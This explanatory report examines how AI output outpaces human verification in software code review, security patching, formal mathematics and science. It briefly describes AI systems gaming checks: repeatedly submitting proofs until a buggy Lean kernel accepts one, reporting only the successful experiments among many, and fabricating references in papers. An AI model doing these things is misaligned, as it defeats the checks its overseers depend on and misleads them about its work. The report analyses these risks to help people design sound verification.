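Comparing the cost to automate with a worker's wage, and the cost to verify with what an organisation is willing to spend on checking, gives four zones:

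| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be negative even when some tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where agents can do a task cheaply but people can't afford to verify it. Suppose agents can cheaply do 50% of tasks, people can afford to verify 60%, and 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is then minus 10 percentage points, but 10% of all tasks are in the zone. They acknowledge this and say that the size of the zone drives the risk. If agents come to do 90% of tasks cheaply while verification stays at 60%, the zone must contain at least 30% of tasks.

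A firm may find it profitable to use AI without checking its output. Suppose a check costs $20 and always finds a fault if there is one, and one output in a hundred has a fault that would cause $5,000 of damage. An unchecked output causes $50 of damage on average, so checking is worthwhile for society. But if the firm pays for only a tenth of the damage, skipping the check costs it $5 on average and saves it $20. It has a financial reason to check only if it pays for more than 40% of the damage.

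In the general model, firms' spending on verification falls to the minimum as the share of harm they pay for approaches zero. Buyers often can't tell whether anyone has checked an output, so careful firms also risk losing business to cheaper rivals. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the jobs in which future checkers would learn, and that AI checkers may share the mistakes of the systems they check. They assume their cost curves and don't estimate how fast either cost is changing. They also argue that better monitoring tools, simulated practice and stricter liability would make more verification affordable.

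### Is review capacity fixed?

Many results are far easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only moments to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

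The length of a result is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that a brief answer from an AI system may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

How hard work is to check depends partly on what its maker hands over. Someone who sees only the product of two large primes may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but can do so quickly if also given the primes. Wei notes that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases also makes every later check quick. But confirming that a reported fault is real is usually much easier than establishing that there are no faults. A reviewer who approves a program needs some assurance that it has no faults, and someone who wanted to hide one would need only one place to put it.

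Could better AI close the gap by itself? *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) is sceptical, on the grounds that better generation lets one person produce many more items, while better verification still has to be applied to each of them. This is too sweeping, since a test suite that someone writes once can check thousands of later versions. It does hold for any part of a check that needs a person. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) expresses this in a formula. If machines can do a share *m* of the checking, and people have time for a fraction *h* of what remains, the share that gets done is

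*m* + (1 − *m*) × *h*

The 60 items in the earlier example need 1,800 minutes of checking. If machines take over a fifth of it, 1,440 minutes remain, and the reviewers have time for half. The share of checking completed is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, up from 0.4 without machines. But if 600 items arrive, the reviewers have time for only 5% of their part, and the share completed falls to 0.24. As volume grows, this share approaches the 0.2 that machines do alone.

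People's willingness to check also varies. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants engaged more with verification when it took less effort or when the cost of an error was more obvious. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) models scientific reviewers who decide how much time to spend based on how much good they expect it to do. Reviewing capacity can shrink. Achim reports that in six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, well before AI chatbots were widely used. AI can also free up time for checking. In a survey Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

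### When the gap widens anyway

Review capacity is the reviewers' total time divided by the human time each item needs. *G* therefore pulls away from *H* if output grows faster than extra reviewers and quicker checks can raise capacity. If output doubles every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, the human time per item has to halve every year to keep up. A 30-minute check would have to take less than a minute after five years. A tool that halves the time per item once would offset only one year of that growth.

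Checking can keep up with production if the human time per item can fall almost to zero. For example, a small trusted program can verify every step of a formal proof, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Checking can also keep up if an organisation limits production to what people can check. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that requiring a person to read every line does this, but loses most of the agents' speed.

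Not everything that an AI system generates belongs in *G*, either. OpenAI's model worked through many ideas for the unit distance problem, but the mathematicians had to check only the finished proof. A designer who generates 500 logos and uses one has to check only that one for resemblance to somebody else's trademark. There is more to check when more of the output is used.

Better models can increase the burden of checking even as they make mistakes less often. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing overloaded review, notes that greater accuracy can lead to a larger volume of output. If the error rate halves and the volume triples, the total number of errors rises by 50%, and each error is harder to find because it is surrounded by more correct work. Each item can also take people longer to check. *Managing Verification Debt* observes that more capable models can take researchers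 into fields beyond their own expertise, where they have to learn the subject or find someone who knows it before they can check anything.

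## Code: what happens when agents write more than reviewers can read

Professional programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. The author of a change submits a pull request, which shows the proposed lines and describes their purpose. One or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for revisions. After approval, the author merges the change into the main version. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several goals of review besides catching defects, including spreading knowledge and sharing ownership of the code. Code-hosting platforms log when each pull request arrives, who comments and when it merges, so researchers can measure how well review keeps up with production.

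Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* by the news outlet Infobae (October 2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures don't show how closely anyone read the code.

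Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that lines per change rose by 105.9% on average in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Together, the two figures imply roughly three times as many lines per developer for colleagues to read. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

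Meta now lets an automated system approve some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Engineers undo changes that went through this system a third as often as other changes. But the system selects changes that already look safe, so the comparison doesn't show whether it reviews as well as a person would.

### What agents changed at 718 firms

The broadest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They study agents separately from AI assistants, which only suggest code or answer questions while a programmer works.

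A firm's output changes for many reasons, so comparing it before and after adoption would not isolate the effect of AI. Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting at different times. In its simplest form:

effect = change at firms that adopted − change over the same period at firms that had not

Suppose pull requests rise by 35% at firms that have just adopted agents and by 10% at firms that haven't. The estimated effect is 25 percentage points, which is valid only if pull requests would have grown at similar rates in both groups without AI. Chen and Stratton think that is plausible, because the date of adoption depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. But if some firms adopted agents as part of a wider reorganisation, the estimate would include the reorganisation's effects too.

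| Measure (August version) | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change; growth above 12% ruled out |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. A firm resolves a task once the code is in use. Finished work may have grown a little after firms adopted agents, but much less than the amount of code did. The count could miss growth if tasks had become bigger, so the economists used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average didn't change. They also found no significant effect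 on employment, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total workforce.

Much of the extra code got held up in review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on what changed after firms adopted agents. The average time between submitting and merging a pull request rose by 49%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

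*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes the difference to the human-led work that follows coding.

### Reviewers slowed down and sent more back

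At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers on average took longer and sent more work back. People often worry that overloaded reviewers will instead approve changes without reading them. Romanchuk and Bondar expected this of software teams, and the patent examiners described earlier did become more lenient when they had less time.

It is less certain how much more carefully reviewers read. The 49% increase is in elapsed time, which includes time a pull request spends waiting for attention. Some of the extra comments may also have come from AI tools, which were writing 23.3% of review comments at these firms by March 2026. If the 35% rise includes AI comments, and there were none before, people were leaving only about 4% more comments per pull request. The near doubling in requests for changes is stronger evidence that reviewers were not just approving everything, although it may reflect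 worse code as well as stricter reviewers. Bigger changes don't seem to be the main explanation, since 30% more lines across 23% more pull requests makes each one only about 6% longer on average.

The evidence on bugs comes from the paper's 14 November update, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026 and changes the estimates throughout. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the update. After firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and finished tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result slightly above the ceiling in the August version. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly below zero.

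Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code and that what they ship breaks more often. After reading the update, he withdrew both claims. He now thinks review is working as a safeguard, though under heavy load.

The update also suggests that firms can expand their review capacity, up to a point. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. But people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a new hire can't immediately take over much of the work. Their simulation of the years to 2031 predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% and then level off if review stays at its current pace, or rise by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that figures like these will tempt firms to make review look faster by automatically approving more changes,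 which would shorten the time to approval even if nobody understood the code.

Every firm in the study pays for software to analyse its engineering work, and Woodruff suspects such firms are more disciplined than average. Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and often propose changes, may behave differently. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories. After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. AI may still be one of those trends, because developers can use it without leaving a trace in a repository.

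Not all commercial firms respond by reviewing more strictly. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized company that told its staff to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines the effects of such a mandate and finds no clear evidence that lenient review let more faults through. Developers submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after other changes, but they also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were simply busier. After the researchers allowed for this, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They call the result suggestive because their data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

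Results also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents on popular software projects. The odds that a project would later undo a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times the same baseline for the worst. Overall, agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than people's, though people may have given agents easier, better-defined tasks.

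Reviewers seem to give running the code a higher priority when AI wrote it. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities by time spent, with 1 being the most. Running the code to see what it does had an average rank of 5.98 for changes written by people and 4.91 for changes written by AI. This makes sense if AI-written code tends to look right whether or not it is. Because the ranks are relative, they don't show how many extra minutes anyone spent.

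### What bug counts miss

A bug count includes only the faults that somebody noticed and reported, and it may count a misaligned button the same as a failure that stops customers from paying. Woodruff points out that Chen and Stratton have no data on incidents such as outages. But one engineer they interviewed blamed AI-written code for outages at the engineer's company, which now requires a senior colleague to approve such code.

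Some faults take a long time to appear. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken the way people nearly always view their mail. The team realised this only after merging it. A security flaw can go unnoticed for much longer, since the program may work perfectly until someone attacks it.

Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that teams also use review to share knowledge and to teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. These benefits can be lost without any increase in bugs. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how review had changed since AI-assisted coding, 62% agreed that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee said he was no longer training engineers, only passing comments back to their language models. But developers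 were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up their own understanding of the code.

Losing that understanding would eventually make a team less able to review code. If reviewers mostly check code they already know, a team that merges code nobody has studied will later have fewer people who can check changes to it.

### Why AI review hasn't relieved the pressure

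Newman and colleagues studied one large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 developers, mostly with very heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses, some partial, for a response rate of 9%.

Among those with experience from before AI-assisted coding, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and 22% said it had become easier. Many also reported more pressure to review quickly. One interviewee said of impatient authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Other common complaints were larger pull requests and authors who couldn't explain their own changes.

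In the survey, 47% said they now review less thoroughly than they want to more often than before, while 19% said this happens less often. This seems to conflict with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers slowed down and asked for more changes. The firms may differ. Reviewers could also spend more time and still review less thoroughly than they think the code needs, particularly if pull requests are getting bigger, as most of the developers surveyed said.

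Most respondents (82%) had already used AI to help with reviews. Among people with experience of AI review, 78% said it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it made them faster. But when Newman and colleagues tested whether developers had used AI for review or seen AI-generated comments, and how often, none of these measures was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, with a correlation of 0.16.

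Newman and colleagues think it more likely that people turn to AI because they have too much to review than that AI review made matters worse. One interviewee built a reviewing agent when he realised he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. Without it, he might have been further behind. But AI comments take time to read and check. Over half of the developers said the comments were too wordy or complex at least half the time, and a similar share said the comments missed important issues just as often.

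### The practices developers found useful

Newman and colleagues also asked which practices had helped, apart from using AI to write review comments. Respondents marked the practices they had used or seen, then picked the two most helpful. A practice that few respondents marked can't get many votes, so the last column of the table divides each practice's votes by the share of respondents who marked it.

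| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Votes as a share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain what the change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
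| A change must be finished before review, for example by passing its tests | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about how people should review | 22% | 3% | 14% |

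The two most popular practices give the author more of the work. The author can explain in two sentences why a change exists, which a reviewer might otherwise spend twenty minutes working out. Adding people or hours got fewer votes, even though nearly a third of respondents had seen it done. This may be because new reviewers don't know the code, or because the volume of changes soon uses up the extra time.

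Training did best among those who had tried it, but few had. People who have seen only one or two practices have little else to choose. These figures measure what developers found helpful. Newman and colleagues didn't test whether the practices improved code or shortened queues.

Self-review also works only if authors do it. One engineering manager asks everyone on his team to run a reviewing agent before submitting a change. He then asks an AI for the same review to find out whether they did.

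Some interviewees wanted to know whether AI had written a change, because they look for different mistakes in AI-written and human-written code. One said that with human-written code he checks the logic of every condition. Another said that if AI did the whole job, she also has to ask whether the change is the right one. Others found labels for AI-written changes useless in practice, or pointed out that it is hard to say how much of a change AI wrote.

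### Security flaws: finding outruns fixing

AI can also search existing software for security flaws, which creates another queue. The software's maintainers have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, fix it without breaking anything else, and get the new version to users. On many open-source projects, the maintainers are volunteers.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. About 4% of this total had a recorded fix. The backlog is large, although some of the reports may be recent, and the true share could be higher if maintainers have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it.

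An unread pull request usually stays out of the program until someone approves it, but a reported security flaw is already in software in use, so its users remain exposed while the report waits. Even if AI also writes the repair, someone has to check that it fixes the flaw without introducing another, and that check joins the same queue as every other code change.

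## Mathematics and science: results that no single expert can judge

Programmers can test a change by running it, but mathematicians have mostly had to check each other's proofs by reading them, which can take a long time. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians spent two months on it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic. Wiles needed a year to repair it. AI systems now produce hundreds of proofs, including some that anyone can check in minutes and others that nobody could read in a lifetime.

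### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, you can undo the map locally. According to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture, you can undo the map everywhere if the determinant is the same nonzero number at every point.

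On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

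The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *xy* is −3/2 and *u* is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero by similar calculations. Since the three points have the same image, the map has no inverse. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a short calculation.

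The example, like a finished sudoku, is far easier to check than to find. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. They also showed that the example gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, though it leaves the two-dimensional case open.

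### How a computer checks a proof

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper in which an internal Claude model settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are infinite-dimensional spaces with lengths and angles. It asks whether every linear operator that never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. In three dimensions, for example, spinning a globe maps its axis into itself, because the axis stays where it is. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space that maps no such subspace into itself. The paper is only five pages long, so a specialist can read it, and Anthropic's researchers did. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that a computer check also succeeded.

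That check used Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check. A person or an AI system then writes a proof detailed enough that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" while they work, but a finished proof must not contain that word.

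With this arrangement, nobody has to trust the author. If the kernel is sound, it will reject any false step, however large or unreliable the software that produced the proof. People can also export a proof and check it with other programs, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura, points out in *The State of Lean* (2026).

But a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because of a mistake in how its kernel handled one kind of definition. The developers said they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have the same mistake. However, Lean (2026) warns that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated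 one in nanoda, and Kumar demonstrated this. An honest author is very unlikely to hit both bugs by accident, but the risk is greater with an AI system that keeps trying proofs until the checker accepts one.

Running several checkers is therefore worth the effort. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of Anthropic's proof, which passed three kernels, each written in a different programming language.

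### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the possible mismatch "specification risk" and leave people responsible for it.

Suppose that someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes this statement instead:

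For every even number *n* greater than 2, there are a prime *p* and a whole number *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*.

The one-line proof sets *p* to 2 and *q* to *n* − 2. Lean would accept it because it is correct. But the author forgot to require that *q* also be prime, so the theorem is trivial and has nothing to do with Goldbach's problem.

Other mistakes come to light because they make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but won't accept any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy doesn't block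 the proof, so human readers need to look hardest for missing conditions and for definitions that are too loose.

The formal statement of the invariant subspace problem had to be about the right kind of space. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so even a flawless formal proof about them would have shown nothing new. *Go Check Yourself* unfolded the definitions and found that the statement is about Hilbert spaces.

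Lean code can also mislead readers when it doesn't cover a paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that have Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and a Lean expert can usually spot the difference quickly, but only by opening the file. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

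Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* gives a similar warning about its collection of AI-formalised research. Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original ones.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of moves that you can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups are built from simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem sorts all the finite simple groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, known as the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. The usual estimate of the proof's length is 15,000 pages, although Scientific American noted in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000.

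Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete computer-checked version of the theorem's proof on 26 October. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

Translating the articles into Lean exposed errors in them. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by a different route. Expert readers make mistakes too, and on a proof this long, checking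 by computer was stricter than their reading.

People still have to check the definitions on which the final statement depends, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard says that these are contained in about 5,600 lines. At a minute a line, reading them would take 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks, while reading all 43.1 million lines would take about 360 working years. The computer has made the job feasible, though tedious, but Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

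He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom's agents had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so no proof could exist. This argument doesn't cover a definition that is too loose and admits groups that don't belong. Such a definition would make the theorem easier to prove, and only someone reading it would notice the mistake.

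### What the researcher on the Fermat project inspected

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof. It has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that originated at Columbia University's DAPLab and whose builders include the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent picks an unproved statement and either proves it or splits it into smaller ones.

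Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote none of the mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Peng's only mathematical guidance was an occasional instruction, such as to get a theorem of Barry Mazur's done soon. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and reviewed each other's. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma as true, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had settled by argument alone. These reviews mainly saved work, since Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of a false lemma.

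Peng and his colleagues could therefore read the goal in full, follow a running count of proved theorems and, at the end, see the results of checks by several programs. The platform's check was incomplete when it marked the theorem as proved, because it had tested each piece separately. The team recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project. Two outside tools checked the released files. One confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file, and the other, nanoda, accepted every part of the proof. Nobody appears to have read the proof from end to end. According to its documentation, it "has not been refereed as mathematics".

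The arrangement is sound for this theorem because the statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader can judge it without knowing the advanced mathematics used in the proof. If an agent had defined an intermediate concept oddly, the concept might have been useless for the proof, but it couldn't have changed what the final statement means. The final statement of the classification is harder to judge because it uses the complicated definitions.

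| Result | Length of the proof | What a person must read to know what it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A formula and a short calculation | The formula |
| Invariant subspace problem | 5 pages | A short statement and standard definitions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | One line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines of Lean | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

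Outsiders can repeat these checks only if they have the hardware. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about it until he saw it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the proof then compiled. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

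### Research without a proof checker

Most scientific claims have no formal statement that a kernel could check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions whose human investigators had not yet published their work. The agents did all the engineering, but those investigators rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that working code and a finished study are not enough to make a result sound. The people who rejected the results had already worked on the same questions, and few referees know a paper's subject that well.

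Questions with a single right answer should be easier to grade, if the grader has the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. The graders at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

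Once an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the answer key, the key is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. Suppose the key is wrong on three of 50 problems and the model is wrong on one other. They disagree on four problems, and the model is right on three, but someone has to redo all four calculations to find out which three. If the key and the model give the same wrong answer, nobody has a reason to check it. Redoing the whole set would take an expert up to 50 days, while running the model on it costs less than $150 in computing.

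Referees also need evidence that papers often leave out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what developers make public about "AI scientist" systems, mainly in computing and AI research. These systems carry out some or all of a research project, from the idea to the written paper. Of 24 systems that can be run, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds (which fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (which record what it did) needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported a method for checking whether a finding was new. Ding and colleagues treat this last figure as a rough guide because their two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about what had been released.

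Without a trace, a referee can't tell how many attempts came before the one in the paper. Suppose that an AI system runs 20 experiments on an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A paper that reports only the successful experiment can look sound, with working code and a correct calculation. People can also report selectively, but an AI system with many parallel copies can run 20 experiments in an afternoon. Reading the paper more carefully doesn't help, because the evidence is in the experiments it omits.

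Nine of the systems in the survey were said to close the research loop, feeding results back into their next experiments without a person. Seven simply reran steps mechanically, and the evidence for another came only from its developers. The ninth, the only one with outside validation, predates language-model agents. Physical experiments provide a stronger test, but someone still has to interpret the measurements. An automated laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, and other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

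### More papers than referees can read

Journals and conferences were short of referees before AI systems could write papers. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review), in which authors who started using language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Some of this is presumably good work that would otherwise have taken longer to write, but all of it needs referees.

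Some referees now use AI themselves. By one estimate in *Flow-by-Flow*, 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. About one in 20 papers accepted at two other computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up. Checking that a cited paper exists is one of a referee's easiest tasks, so referees who miss made-up references are unlikely to be catching subtle errors in the argument.

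Recruiting more referees helps only for a while, like any one-off increase in review capacity. When the work grows by 30% a year, it takes only 2.6 years to fill a doubled capacity. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv began limiting submissions instead, accepting no more than two a month from each person.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to limit submissions and test whether authors understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, which are listed publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* contained 1,665 papers, compared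 with about 800 for earlier editions. The cap does not limit the number of authors, and the committee would need about twice as many reviewers as before to give each paper the same attention.

A video of authors explaining their paper can reveal that they don't know what it says. It is weaker evidence that the theorem is true, because people can fluently explain a proof that contains a mistake. A formal proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the authors understand their paper.

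### Does anyone have to understand the proof?

Tao was sure that the Jacobian counterexample was correct but still found it baffling. The map is made up of three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most seven. Each polynomial has at most 120 coefficients, so there are at most 360 to adjust. But the map's Jacobian determinant can have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them have to be zero. Tao writes that the construction looks like a "massive miracle". Other people then explained it geometrically, and he worked out his own version with fewer surprises.

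One view is that it is often enough to know that a result is true. The MIT notes say that once a theorem is in a formal library, anyone can use it with confidence without fully understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. Mathematicians were already doing something similar with the classification of finite simple groups, since few of those who use it can have read the whole proof. Anthropic also suggests that formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with the volume of work AI produces.

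The opposing view is that a proof should explain why something is true and suggest what to try next. Anthropic itself says that a formal proof shouldn't replace one that people can follow. Stange and Harriss (2026) stress in *Illustration beyond Proof* that mathematicians do much besides writing proofs, including making pictures that appeal to the senses. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, welcomed Claude's proof as an extraordinary achievement. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

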